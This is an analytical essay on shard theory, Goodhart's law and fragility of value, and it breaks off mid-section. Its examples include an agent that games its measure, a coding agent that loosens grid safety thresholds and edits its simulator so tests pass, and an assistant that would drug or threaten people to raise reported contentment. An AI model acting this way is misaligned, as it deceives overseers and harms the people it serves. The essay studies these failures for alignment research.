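# Would a shard-based AI maximize its care for humans or only satisfice it?

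## The question and the shard account of values

Shard theory is an account of what a learning agent's values are and how they form. AI alignment researchers Quintin Pope and Alex Turner set it out in September 2022 in the essay *The Shard Theory of Human Values*. They describe a person's values as a large collection of learned influences on decisions, each of which switches on in certain kinds of situations, rather than as a formula on which the person tries to score well. They call these influences shards and expect AI systems that learn from reward to acquire them too.

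If the shard account of values is right, an old worry about AI may need restating. The worry, called "fragility of value", is that a powerful system with slightly wrong values would produce a future containing little that people want. This assumes that the system would maximize its values. Would an AI made of shards maximize its care for people?

Suppose a company trains an assistant by rewarding it for helping people. During training, people who get real help usually say afterwards that they feel content, and people who get poor help usually don't, so the assistant learns to care that people report being content. These reports usually match people's welfare, but a patient may say she feels fine just to get the nurse out of the room, and a drug, a threat or a rigged survey could raise reported contentment while making lives worse. In this report, an assistant's *care value* is the shard,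 or group of shards, that moves it towards what it has learned to regard as helping people, and its *concept of care* is whatever that value responds to. This assistant's concept of care is slightly wrong because it is based on reported contentment rather than welfare.

*Reward* is a number that the training process computes after the agent acts. The training algorithm uses it to adjust the agent so that the computations behind a well-rewarded action become more likely to run again, and the agent doesn't need to receive the number as input. A *policy* is the agent's complete rule for choosing its next action in its current situation. A *world model* is the agent's set of predictions about what the world contains and what different actions would lead to. A *plan* is a sequence of possible future actions, whose result the agent can predict with its world model. A *utility function* ranks all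 outcomes by giving each one a number, and a consistent agent acts as if it were choosing the option with the highest expected number. The assistant can have a policy, a world model and plans without containing an explicit utility function.

### How reinforcement forms a shard

David Udell's *Shard Theory* (2022) describes the research program as an attempt to explain how the reinforcement an agent receives relates to the values it ends up with. When an agent does something and reward follows, learning strengthens the computations that were active just before the reward. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a short notice from the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), where Turner was a postdoc, uses friendship as an example. When a person sees a friend smile, the brain's reward circuitry fires. Credit assignment, the step that determines which earlier thoughts get strengthened, then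 favors thoughts like "tell a joke" or "go and see her". After many such episodes, the person has a lasting tendency to think of the friend in the right circumstances.

Pope and Turner's favorite example is a baby with a pouch of juice. The sugar triggers reward, which at first strengthens only the habit of grabbing a pouch within reach, then the habit of moving towards one, and later the habit of working out where one might be. By then the shard responds to juice as an item in the baby's world model and no longer just to a sweet taste. In *Shard Theory in Nine Theses* (2022), a summary and critique of the program, AI safety researcher Lawrence Chan (posting as LawrenceC) includes as a central claim that most shards attach to concepts in the world model rather than to raw sensations or the reward signal.

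The assistant's training reward might have been a rating that a contractor typed into a form. Its care value attaches to a different concept, people saying they are content, which happened to be present when the ratings were high. In a 2023 interview on the podcast AXRP, Pope compared reward to a chisel. Reward shapes the AI's values, but the AI need not value reward itself.

### Bids, and the type of a shard

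Several shards may be active at once, but an agent can do only one thing at a time. Shard theorists say, figuratively, that shards "bid" for plans. An active shard alters the agent's planning in whatever ways made its favored plans more likely in the past. For example, if remembering juice has often led to plans that ended in getting juice, reinforcement will have strengthened the habit of remembering it at such moments. As Chan points out, a shard by default does no planning of its own, which distinguishes shard theory from older models that divide a mind into several small agents, each with its own utility function.

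Chan also gives a toy model of the contest. Each active shard outputs a number, z, and the agent follows that shard with a probability equal to e^z divided by the sum of e^z over all the active shards. Suppose a user writes to the assistant in distress, and the care value outputs 2 while a shard for finishing the task quickly outputs 1. The assistant follows the care value with a probability of about 73%. If the next job is to tidy a log file, which involves no person, the care value might output −1 against the same 1. The probability then drops to about 12% because the situation has changed, even though the assistant's values have not.

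Turner writes the policy as a function, π: C → Δ(A), where C is the set of mental contexts the agent can be in, A is the set of actions open to it, and Δ(A) is the set of probability distributions over those actions. Contexts include the agent's thoughts as well as its perceptions, and actions include choosing what to think about next. A shard is a part of the machinery that computes π. It takes a mental context as input and outputs a pressure on the next thought or action, whereas a utility function takes an outcome and outputs a number.

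Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, brought up people who keep Oreos out of sight to avoid temptation, and Pope used the case to explain how shards differ from fixed utilities. Hiding the Oreos makes sense if seeing one activates one set of shards, while quiet reflection activates another set that favors plans to keep them out of view. Hiding them would achieve nothing for someone who gave fixed utilities to eating an Oreo and to staying fit, because that person would compare the two and act on the result whether or not the Oreos were visible.

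### A candy shard and a care value

Turner spells out what a value might look like at close range with a shard for candy, made up of smaller rules, or subshards. Three of them are, roughly:

1. If the thing in the middle of the visual field looks like candy, grab it.
2. If hunger is above 50, sugar level is below 6 and the plan now taking shape makes candy obtainable, set getting candy as a subgoal.
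3. If someone says "candy" and hunger is above 20, salivate.

A real person would have thousands of these, the residue of tens of thousands of reinforcement events. A matching fragment of the assistant's care value might run:

1. If a user's message contains signs of distress, deal with the distress before the task.
2. If the plan now taking shape affects someone, and the world model predicts that this person would afterwards report being less content, look for a change to the plan.
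3. If a user signs off abruptly, check whether the last answer solved the problem.

Turner argues that a person's candy shard can change a lot and the person will still value candy. For example, we could delete the third rule, lower the hunger threshold from 20 to 14, or let the word "sweets" set the rule off in place of "candy". Nobody would say that such a person now pursues a corrupt proxy for the real thing. The same goes for the assistant if it loses its rule about abrupt sign-offs.

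Some changes do more harm than a missing rule. Replacing "candy" with "flower" throughout the rules would produce someone who eats flowers when hungry. Turner therefore requires that the core concept stay roughly intact, though two people can both value candy with somewhat different ideas of what candy is. The assistant's mistake falls between these two cases in severity. Its second rule uses predicted *reports* of contentment where a better-trained assistant's would use welfare. The two versions would lead to the same plan for nearly every request a user might make, and would differ only when someone's report doesn't match their welfare. How often the assistant meets such cases, and whether anything in it leads it to seek them out, will matter more than the existence of the error.

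Turner acknowledges that dependence on context also has a drawback, since a value that influences decisions in one setting may not do so in another where people would want it to. An assistant that learned its care value in conversations might have few active care rules while it designs a chemical plant. In that case, even a flawless concept of care would not make the people living near the plant any safer.

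### Why Turner calls maximizing a value a "type error"

Turner says that the idea of the assistant maximizing its care value, taken literally, is a type error because it gives an operation the wrong kind of input, like asking for the square root of a word. Maximizing requires a quantity, such as the number a utility function returns for each outcome. A bundle of rules about what to do on hearing the word "candy" does not obviously supply a quantity, and it need not even rank its own outputs.

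One could invent a quantity to maximize, such as how strongly the shard's circuits fire. But the situation that makes them fire hardest would probably be some freak stimulus that few people would call a life rich in candy. Pope made a similar point on the AXRP podcast, using surgery as the example. The brain contains learned assessors that register how well things are going, yet people do not want an operation that would leave them completely convinced all is well. The assessors' readings help shape what people do, but they are not people's goal. Similarly, the input that most strongly activates the assistant's care value might be a garbled message full of distress cues, and nothing in the three rules above would make the assistant seek one out.

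Saying that the assistant must have a utility function in some sense doesn't help predict its behavior if the same can be said of everything. Pope replied to this argument on AXRP that one can also describe a rock or a brick as maximizing something.

Still, the type error is a weaker objection than it may seem. Turner concedes that the complaint is partly pedantic, because most people who talk of maximizing their values mean doing as well as they can by what they care about. For the assistant, that would mean getting as many people as possible to report as much contentment as possible, a quantity it could estimate with a good world model. The shard account itself also involves scores and rankings. Turner's rough code for an agent that values diamonds starts from an empty plan, draws five possible changes at a time, and adopts one if the diamond shard gives its predicted consequences a higher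 score. Pope describes two main forms that human values take, the ability to rank plans and a bias in which plans come to mind.

If a shard scores plans, a search could maximize that score. Such an agent would differ from the maximizer people have long worried about in how widely it searches and what guides the search, but the type of a shard doesn't determine either one.

### The maze study and what came after it

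In his December 2022 critique, Chan suggested looking for shards in some small game-playing networks that Lauro Langosco and colleagues had trained. In 2023, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues examined the internals of one of those networks in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*. Turner proposed and supervised the project, so it was not an independent test of the theory, but it is the most direct early experiment on the theory's account of goals.

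The network has 3.5 million parameters and receives each maze as a small color image. Langosco's team rewarded it for reaching cheese, which in every training maze lay somewhere in the 5 × 5 block of squares at the top right. Going to the cheese and going to the top right would therefore have earned much the same reward. Once the cheese could lie anywhere, the network went to it in some mazes and passed it by to head for the corner in others.

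Mini and colleagues tested whether the choice followed a pattern. They used about 5,000 mazes with a "decision square", a fork where the path to the cheese leaves the path to the corner. They fitted a logistic regression, a formula that turns a few measurements into a probability, to three distances: from the corner to the cheese, from the fork to the cheese in steps, and from the fork to the cheese in a straight line. On mazes not used in the fitting, the formula predicted the network's choice 82.4% of the time, compared with 71.4% for always guessing "cheese". The straight-line distance improved the predictions even after accounting for the number of steps. That would be odd if the network were only weighing the length of the walk, because the walls block the straight route. They concluded that seeing cheese nearby activates the network's cheese-seeking.

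The team also found that, about halfway through the network, 11 of 128 channels (grids of numbers that the network computes from the image) track the position of the cheese. When they replaced the values in these channels with values from a maze where the cheese was elsewhere, the network's preferred move at the fork changed in 40% of 200 mazes, compared with 11% when the values came from a different maze with its cheese in the same place. Setting just one of the layer's 32,768 numbers to a high value was often enough to send the network to a location the team chose. This failed for some locations, mostly those far from the route to the corner. Moving the real cheese steered the network more effectively than editing all 11 channels, so the network must contain other cheese-seeking circuits that the team did not find.

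Another intervention used what the team called a cheese vector, the difference that the presence of cheese makes to the network's internal activity. Subtracting this vector made the network much less likely to go for the cheese, but adding it had no effect on cheese-seeking. With a similar vector for the top-right corner, adding it drew the network to the corner, while subtracting it changed little. The researchers could subtract the cheese vector and add the corner vector at the same time, and were surprised that neither change interfered with the other.

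So one trained network can hold at least two goals, features of the situation help determine which one guides its behavior, and an experimenter can influence each separately. This is a small-scale example of what shard theory describes, but it does not yet prove the theory. The formula is eleven points more accurate than a constant guess, but it still mispredicts more than one choice in six. A single utility function that valued both the cheese and the corner, and discounted each by its distance, would also produce choices that vary with distance. The straight-line result is the main evidence against this interpretation. The network is also much simpler than the assistant. It moves through a grid, and nothing in the study suggests that it can examine its own goals.

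Later work on a different puzzle, Sokoban, complicates this account. In Sokoban the player pushes boxes onto targets, and one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied a Sokoban network built without an explicit world model. They trained simple readouts, called probes, to predict from the network's internal activity at each square whether it would later push a box off that square, and in which direction. These probes did far better than similar ones given only the board. Combined across squares, their predictions outline a plan. In one example, the network first planned a short route that was blocked, then replaced it with a longer one. By editing the network's internal activity, the researchers could steer it into forming and carrying out plans they had chosen.

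*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) also reports plans inside a network of this design, and links this to the risk that a network comes to optimize for an unintended goal. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) traces the planning to the network's filters, and reports that showing the network the opening board ten times, which gives it extra time to compute, raises its solve rate by 4.7%.

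Shard theory requires a planner that shards can influence, and here reinforcement alone produced one. But a network that drafts a plan, evaluates it and replaces it with a better one already does a modest kind of search that its designers did not build in. An assistant trained by reward might likewise learn far more than a set of reflexes.

### Doubts about the theory itself

The most basic complaint about shard theory is that it lacks a clear definition of a shard. In late 2022, Chan could find neither a precise definition nor a procedure for identifying the shards in a given network. The theory also didn't specify what form the shards' bids take, how much weight each shard has, or how the planner combines the bids into one action. Mini and colleagues found channels that track cheese in one network, but their finding doesn't provide a rule for finding shards in other networks.

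Without a definition of "shard", part of the theory risks being true of everything. Chan observes that almost any policy, including that of a perfect utility maximizer, can be divided into fragments that act in particular contexts. The substantive claim is that these fragments come in bundles, each about a different thing, such as juice or friendship, but Chan reports that this does not match his inner experience. The missing definition matters in practice because two people could agree that the assistant is "made of shards" and still disagree about whether it will maximize reported contentment.

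Chan also doubts that reward is as absent from an agent's goals as the chisel comparison suggests. The more varied the training tasks, the fewer stand-ins for reward will match it on all of them, and training will then favor agents that aim at reward itself. An assistant trained on many cases where users' contentment and their ratings did not match might learn to care about ratings. A reply in the discussion below Chan's essay describes a hypothetical glitch that would give the StarCraft-playing system AlphaStar a million points for one exact sequence of 300 actions. Training strengthens only what an agent has done, so a system that never stumbles on the sequence never learns to seek it. The reply is sound, but it defends the theory best where high-reward tricks are hard to find, and a more capable agent will find more of them.

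The neuroscience is also disputed. Pope and Turner assume that most of the brain's circuits start out close to random, that the brain learns by predicting its own sensory input, and that crude, genetically fixed reward circuitry shapes the rest of what it learns. Behavior geneticists, however, find that values run in families for reasons other than upbringing. A 2015 meta-analysis of twin studies covering 17,804 traits found an average heritability of 49%, and estimates for political values are about 40%. Pope told AXRP that he expects a roughly even split between genes and environment for almost any behavioral trait. He thinks genes mainly set what the brain finds rewarding and seldom encode a value directly. He admitted that religiousness is one of the harder traits to explain this way.

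A rat experiment that Pope described in the same interview poses another problem for the theory. Researchers sprayed very salty water into rats' mouths, and the rats learned to avoid the sprayer. The researchers then injected the rats with a compound that mimics severe salt deprivation, and the rats went straight to the sprayer. Reinforcement cannot have taught them to do this, because all their experience of the sprayer had been bad. Pope's explanation is that the genome supplies a switch that attaches to what the rat has learned about where salt is. This is reasonable, but it conflicts with the definition of a shard, because it means that some influences on decisions do not get their direction from past reward.

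The essay *Shard theory is it true for humans* draws on cognitive science to critique the theory. It grants that context shapes a great deal of learned behavior but objects to what the theory leaves out. Conditioning, as in the juice story, is only one of several kinds of learning. People also direct their attention from the top down, according to goals they hold consciously. For example, someone on a diet may reach for the juice and then stop. People also take many of their long-term aims from what others tell them. In a comment on the essay, a researcher with 23 years in computational cognitive neuroscience argues that shard theory describes today's reinforcement-trained networks well, but that human-level systems will need explicit goals, which they will choose by a separate process.

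Shard theory could be wrong about people and still be right about machines, which start with less built-in structure than a baby. The commenter's objection is the more serious one here, because an assistant that adopts explicit goals might one day adopt "people report being content" as a goal.

The assistant might act on its care value in three ways. It might *maximize*, searching very widely for the future in which people report the most contentment and working to bring it about. It might *satisfice*, accepting any option that brings reported contentment up to a set level. Or it might *steer contextually*, with the care value pushing its thoughts and actions towards people's contentment in the situations that activate that value, without a top score to reach or a set level at which to stop.

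## Fragility of value and the optimization it depends on

An assistant that maximized reported contentment would be an example of what AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky warned about in his January 2009 essay *Value is Fragile*. He claimed that the future "will contain almost nothing of worth" unless the goals that shape it reliably inherit the details of human morals and of the standards people use to revise them.

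One of Yudkowsky's examples is boredom. Suppose an AI takes on everything people value except their dislike of repetition. It finds the best experience by the standards it did inherit and replays it forever, because the thousandth replay scores as high as the first. Most people would call this future worthless, even though the AI got nearly everything right. In another example, the missing value is contact with reality, and the AI keeps people in machines that feed them pleasant illusions. Yudkowsky didn't think every omission would be fatal, but he thought any one of several would be.

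A weak taste for novelty does far less harm in a person. Someone who eats the same breakfast every day and rereads the same five novels can have a good life and be a good neighbor. Unlike the AI in the boredom example, this person isn't choosing from all possible futures and couldn't impose their choice on everyone else. Yet Yudkowsky's central claim is only about what the AI's values lack.

### Three claims inside the argument

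The philosopher Joe Carlsmith separates several claims that people tend to run together when they call value fragile. Three of them carry the argument:

1. If two agents have slightly different values, a future that one of them optimizes very intensely will be worth little by the other's values.
2. Sophisticated agents with mature technology will in fact optimize that intensely.
3. Two agents whose psychologies differ slightly will still hold at least somewhat different values after each has thought its values through.

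Carlsmith reserves the term "value fragility" for the claim about diverging values. His main definition concerns the values an agent would endorse on reflection, but he also offers a version without reflection. An AI that optimizes hard for paperclips is dangerous even if it would have preferred staples after more thought. He adds that it may be unclear what it would mean to optimize very hard for a set of values that contradicts itself.

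Either claim could be true without the other. Perhaps a wide range of minds would settle on the same values after enough thought, but any remaining difference would be ruinous under intense optimization. Or perhaps people would still have somewhat different values after reflection, but those differences would matter little even under intense optimization. If small differences in values are ruinous under optimization and reflection doesn't remove them, people should also fear each other. No two people have the same psychology, so each should expect to dislike a future that the other had optimized.

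Yudkowsky and Nate Soares restated the worry in a later book, writing that a future full of flourishing people is not the most efficient way to fulfill an AI's strange purposes. The economist Robin Hanson quotes the passage in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* and suspects that the two regard changes in the values of non-AI descendants as minor. But if slight differences in values are ruinous in general, they would seem to be ruinous in human descendants too.

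Whether slightly different values diverge is partly a mathematical question. The assistant's concept of care is an imperfect measure of people's welfare, and there are theorems about what happens to a goal when someone selects strongly on an imperfect measure of it.

### Four ways a measure stops tracking its goal

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure that tracks a goal tends to stop tracking it once someone optimizes the measure. The economist Charles Goodhart made the original remark about monetary policy in 1975. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms behind the law, each of which could affect the assistant.

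They call the simplest one regressional. Suppose the assistant compares many plans and picks the one with the highest predicted reports of contentment. High reports come partly from high welfare and partly from people who happen to exaggerate, so the top plan will usually have some of both, and people will be less well off than they say. Every imperfect measure has this effect. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a study of agents that are part of the world they act on, points out that it is also the easiest to handle, because an agent that knows how noisy its measure is can use Bayes' rule to discount high scores.

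Extremal Goodhart happens when selection pushes the world outside the range in which the measure tracked the goal. Training included no cases in which people reported contentment because a drug had made them unable to complain, so the assistant had no chance to learn that such reports don't track welfare. The learned relationship may have been a simplification that fit ordinary cases, or the world may work differently past some point. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of an instrument that reads too low in winds stronger than it was designed for. The change can be sudden, which makes this failure harder to anticipate than regressional Goodhart.

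In causal Goodhart, an agent changes the measure without affecting the goal. Gao, Schulman and Hilton describe a case in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Informative answers tend to be long, so a model that learns to grade answers may reward length. Selecting for high grades would then produce longer answers that are no better. The assistant would do something similar if it filled in the contentment surveys itself.

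In adversarial Goodhart, an agent games the measure for its own ends. Users who discover that reporting distress gets them faster service may start to report it when they aren't distressed. An AI can also game the measure used to train it. In 2022 Gao and his co-authors thought their models were too weak to do this and warned that their results might not apply to stronger models.

### What hard selection does on its own

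Selecting hard on an imperfect measure doesn't necessarily destroy value. Suppose an option's score is its true value plus an error, and the two are independent and each follow a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1). Someone draws 1,000 options at random and takes the one with the highest score.

The scores have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The largest of 1,000 standard normal draws averages about 3.24, so the winner scores about 1.41 × 3.24 ≈ 4.6. True value and error contribute equally to the spread of scores, so each supplies half of the winner's score on average, about 2.3. Anyone who expected a true value of 4.6 would be disappointed, and an agent that makes this mistake with its own plans suffers the "optimizer's curse". But a true value of 2.3 is still better than about 99% of the options, and a perfect measure would only have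 raised it to 3.24.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, prove a more general version. Let a be the variance of the true value, b the variance of the error and c their covariance. If the two are jointly normal and a is larger than b, then the average true value of options scoring above a high threshold m approaches

(a + c) / (a + b + 2c) × m.

With a = b = 1 and c = 0, this gives the half in the example, where the result holds even though the variances are equal. The true value rises without limit as the threshold rises, while the correlation between score and true value among the surviving options falls towards zero. In the example, the correlation is 0.71 over all options and about 0.24 among those scoring above 4.6. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this case "benign". The score becomes less and less useful for identifying the best of the top options, but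 those options keep getting better.

The result depends on large errors being very rare. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values falls off more slowly than any exponential. For example, suppose the true value is still standard normal, but the error exceeds x with probability 1/x² for any x of at least 1. Among 1,000 options, the largest error will typically be around 38, while the true values run from about −3 to 3, so the error almost entirely determines which option wins.

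| Options searched | Average true value of the winner, normal error | Average true value of the winner, heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.8 | about 0.3 |
| 1,000 | 2.3 | about 0.08 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.4 | about 0.003 |

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that both patterns are general. Their two theorems concern selecting options above a threshold, and both assume that the error is independent of the true value and that the true value has a finite mean. If the error is heavy-tailed (in a slightly stricter sense than the one above) and its tail is sufficiently heavier than the true value's, the average true value of the selected options approaches the average of the whole pool as the threshold rises. If the error's tail instead shrinks faster than any exponential, as a normal distribution's does, and the true value has no upper bound, the average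 true value of the selected options grows without limit.

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) shows how little selection it can take to reach the harmful range. The paper also assumes that the error is independent of the goal, and it calls Goodhart's law "strong" when, among the top options, higher scores go with lower true value. This can happen when the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's. By the paper's rough rule for such errors, a measure that correlates 0.9 with the goal is safe only for picking about the top half of the options. Safely picking the top 1% would take a correlation of 0.99995.

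Even then, the average true value in the heavy-tailed column falls only towards zero, the average of the pool. As long as the error is independent of the true value, a better option is at least as likely to be chosen as a worse one, so selection can't have a lower expected value than a random pick. The future can be expected to turn out worse than chance, as Yudkowsky feared, only if the error depends on the true value.

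### Errors that grow where welfare is low

Kwa and colleagues found signs of such a connection. AI companies often train a language model to earn high scores from a reward model, a second network trained to predict human ratings. Gao and colleagues had observed that true quality falls if this training goes far enough. Heavy-tailed scores would be one explanation, so Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models on tens of thousands of text samples and also searched for texts with unusually high scores. The scores looked mostly light-tailed, with one ambiguous case. Since light-tailed errors that were independent of quality should have been harmless, they suspect that the errors in Gao's experiments depended on quality.

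Kwa and colleagues also give an example in which the result fails because the error depends on the true value. The true value is standard normal. The error is zero unless the true value lies between −1 and 1, in which case the error is normal with variance 4. The error is light-tailed and averages zero at every level of true value. But nearly all very high scores come from true values between −1 and 1, so the expected true value no longer grows without limit as the score rises. Kwa and colleagues give its limit as 0, although working through the densities gives 1.

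Selection can also do harm when the error depends on the true value. In an example by Majka and El-Mhamdi, the true value can't fall below 0, and large errors are most likely when it is close to 0. Selecting for high scores then pushes the true value of the selected options toward 0. With one choice of parameters, raising the selection threshold tenfold cuts that value by a factor of 100. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case where the true value has no lower bound, and the average true value of the selected options falls without limit even though the error has the same mean and variance whatever the true value is.

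The assistant's errors are probably of this harmful kind. Some people exaggerate their contentment a little for harmless reasons, but producing a very large gap between reports and welfare across a whole population requires drugging people, threatening them or rigging the survey. Drugging or threatening people directly lowers their welfare. Searching for the highest reports would lead the assistant to such plans if they were among its options.

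### Goals that leave something out

Yudkowsky's boredom example involves a missing value rather than a noisy measurement. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) give conditions under which omitting a value is certain to harm people. In their model, people care about several attributes of the world, and the AI's goal covers only some of them. More of any attribute is better for people, and more of any covered attribute also scores higher on the AI's goal. Resources are limited, so the attributes compete for them. The AI optimizes completely, which means it raises its score as far as the limits allow.

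If this process converges, every omitted attribute ends up at its lowest possible level, because otherwise the AI could lower it further to raise an attribute that it counts. This isn't always a disaster. The main theorem requires, roughly, that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad. (Formally, the states that are both feasible and at least as good as any given level must form a compact set.) It also requires that an omitted attribute can fall low enough. Under these conditions, complete optimization of any incomplete goal eventually pushes people's utility below any given level.

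A small example shows why these conditions matter. Let x be people's reported contentment and y their control over their own lives. Suppose x + y can't exceed 10, and measure people's loss as e^−x + e^−y, so each further drop in x or y adds more loss than the last. At the start, x = 3 and y = 7, and the loss is 0.05. Now suppose an assistant maximizes x and ignores y. The loss first falls, to 0.013 at x = 5 and y = 5, but it is back to 0.05 at x = 7 and y = 3, and about 1 at x = 10 and y = 0. If y can go as low as −10, the assistant can push x to 20, for a loss of about 22,000. If y can't fall below 3, the assistant has to stop at x = 7, and people are no worse off than at the start.

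Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also identify two ways to avoid the loss. If the AI leaves the omitted attributes as they were, and its goal matches people's utility on the rest, then every gain it makes toward its goal is also a gain for people. People can also revise the goal often so that it covers whatever currently matters most, as long as the AI changes the world slowly and doesn't waste resources. An assistant made of shards might get some of the first kind of protection from its other values. For example, a separate shard for respecting people's choices could keep y unchanged even though the care value doesn't respond to it.

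Small mistakes other than omission can also have large effects. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) study an AI that slightly confuses what people want for its own sake with what they want for its results. Their example has three states: an ordinary state worth 0 per turn, an unpleasant step worth −1, and a goal worth a large amount, say 20. The agent can reach the goal only through the unpleasant step, and it returns to the ordinary state after the goal. Suppose getting from the ordinary state to the unpleasant step takes 100 turns on average. The best policy then earns 19 every 102 turns, or about 0.19 per turn.

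People choose the unpleasant step whenever they can, so an AI that learns from their choices might rate it at +1. By that rating, staying on the step forever earns 1 per turn, while continuing to the goal earns about 0.21. The maximizer therefore stays on the step, and people get −1 per turn, the worst average possible. An assistant would make a similar mistake if it saw patients repeatedly choose treatment and kept them in treatment for life. The theorem covers only this three-state world, and only when the reward at the goal is large enough and the wait is long enough. The researchers expect similar trouble wherever the best states are hard to revisit and some useful but unpleasant state is easy to stay in.

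### How rare good outcomes would have to be

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), the same three researchers, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, try to show that almost any fixed goal about outcomes leads a sufficiently capable agent to catastrophe. They describe a coding agent that maintains the software of an energy grid and whose goal is to keep outages low and pass simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them, then edits the simulator so that its code still passes. They compare this to recent reports of AI agents that altered the tests meant to measure their work. In 2022, Gao and his co-authors thought their models were not capable of this sort of gaming. The catastrophe in the grid example depends on the agent's competence, since an agent acting at random would probably do little harm.

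Their main theorem gives a minimum for the number of bits of information about people's preferences that a safe goal must contain:

bits ≥ (1/p) × D.

p is the highest chance, averaged over possible environments, that a capable agent could bring about any particular outcome. D measures the distance between an acceptable level of true value and the level that would result from maximizing an arbitrary goal. If the acceptable level is 0.5, the arbitrary goal yields about 0.01 and p is one in a billion, then D is about 2.3 bits, and a goal that achieves the acceptable level needs at least 2.3 billion bits, or about 290 megabytes. A large training set can hold more than that, although only part of it would describe what people want. Marklund and colleagues get prohibitive figures of millions or billions of terabytes because they suppose that specifying even one outcome might take terabytes. How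 much the theorem matters in practice therefore depends on how rare acceptable outcomes are.

The theorem also rests on strong assumptions. It assumes that the goal is fixed and concerns only outcomes, and that the agent knows its environment and picks the policy that best achieves the goal. It also assumes that the true value of each outcome is independent of the value of every other outcome and of what the agent can attain. This last assumption fits the assistant poorly. Its concept of care works in ordinary cases because good outcomes resemble one another, so what it learns about some of them applies to many more. Marklund and colleagues extend the theorem to groups of similar outcomes that share a value, but the groups must still be independent of each other.

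They also prove a more hopeful result, which they call Goldilocks' law. If the agent stays close enough to behavior that would have been harmless anyway, even a tiny amount of information about people's preferences can make some goal useful, so that the agent does better than it would with no goal. The result assumes that there are finitely many policies and outcomes, and that some of the harmless behaviors are better than others. It doesn't show that every slightly wrong goal becomes useful under the same restraint.

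### How much optimization it takes

Carlsmith asks whether the optimization has to be extreme. The paperclip example suggests that it doesn't. Even a half-hearted effort to fill the world with paperclips produces little that people value, and a half-hearted effort to help people produces few paperclips. But a paperclip maximizer's values differ greatly from human values, not just slightly. It also has one simple aim, an appetite for resources that never levels off, and a concern for the whole future. An AI might have none of these features.

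His other example is an AI that tries to be "helpful, harmless, and honest" but has slightly wrong concepts of all three. It is much less clear how hard such an AI would have to pursue its aims, and in what circumstances, before it behaved very differently from an AI with the right concepts. Carlsmith thinks some extremity is needed to break the correlation between values this similar, but he leaves open how much.

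The theorems suggest that the answer isn't a single amount of optimization. Searching a million options was better than searching a thousand when errors were light-tailed and independent, but searching a thousand was already worse than searching a hundred when errors were heavy-tailed. The content of the options matters as much as their number. If the assistant compares a thousand drafts of a reply to a grieving user, perhaps none involves a rigged survey, and the draft with the highest predicted contentment will probably be kind. If it compares a thousand ways to run a country's health service, several might raise reported contentment by making it hard to complain.

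So shard theory can accept that slightly different values diverge under strong optimization, a conditional claim that the theorems support for some kinds of error and omission. It also doesn't need every mind to reach the same values on reflection. But it has to deny the remaining claim, that real agents will optimize that strongly, at least as it applies to the AI's care value. On this view, an assistant made of shards would not search a very wide range of futures for the one that ranks highest by its concept of care.

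Shard theorists can't assume the assistant is a poor planner, because a system that can design a chemical plant must compare many designs. They have to show that when the assistant searches widely, it is looking for a plant that works, and that its care for humans is one influence on which designs it considers and rejects.

The denial also covers only what happens inside the assistant. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues that a trained system doesn't fully satisfy its training objective, and that the objective is at best a proxy for what people want. Shard theorists, who compare reward to a chisel, welcome the first gap. But if a company trains thousands of versions of the assistant and keeps the one whose users report the most contentment, the company is selecting hard on a flawed measure, even if no version of the assistant does so itself.

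## Agents that maximize an evaluator's grade

Shard theory's case against strong optimization begins with agents that try to get high marks from an evaluator. In late 2022 Turner, writing partly with Garrett Baker, argued that many of the arguments that slightly wrong goals would lead to disaster are really about such agents. He thinks people are not like this, that an AI made of shards need not be, and that developers would be foolish to build an agent that is.

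### What makes an agent a grader-optimizer

In the design Turner criticizes, an *actor* proposes plans and a *grader* gives each plan p a number, Grader(p). The agent is a *grader-optimizer* if the actor's main or only aim is a high number.

Suppose a version of the assistant has a built-in forecaster that reads a plan and predicts how content people will report being. If this version mainly wants a high forecast, it is a grader-optimizer. It would prefer a plan that tricks the forecaster into predicting 10 over an honest plan with an accurate forecast of 9. The original assistant cares about the reports people actually give, so a falsely high forecast doesn't get it what it wants.

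Whether a trained agent is a grader-optimizer depends on what it pursues. Grading an agent during training doesn't by itself make it one, because an agent doesn't have to value the reward that shapes it.

An agent can evaluate its plans without being a grader-optimizer. Turner gives the example of thinking of five things to do with his brother and picking the one that sounds the most fun. His gut feeling about each idea is a grade, but he uses it to find a good way to spend the day. He would be a grader-optimizer if his only goal in life were to find the plan he would rate as the most fun.

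Grader-optimization also does not require tampering with the grader. The grade could be the rating that Albert Einstein would have given a plan after thinking about it for a while. Einstein is dead, so an actor cannot tamper with him, but it could still look for a plan that would have fooled him.

Turner denies that a grade is just a slightly inaccurate version of the goal. He expects that two diamond fanatics, one preferring pink and the other white, would both make diamonds if they became superintelligent. An AI that wants high *evaluations* of diamond production would not, because some plan that makes no diamonds would get a higher evaluation than any plan that does.

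### Evaluation-child and value-child

In Turner's main thought experiment, a mother's son has been getting into trouble at school. She can make him care either about working hard and behaving well (*value-child*) or about doing what she would evaluate as working hard and behaving well (*evaluation-child*).

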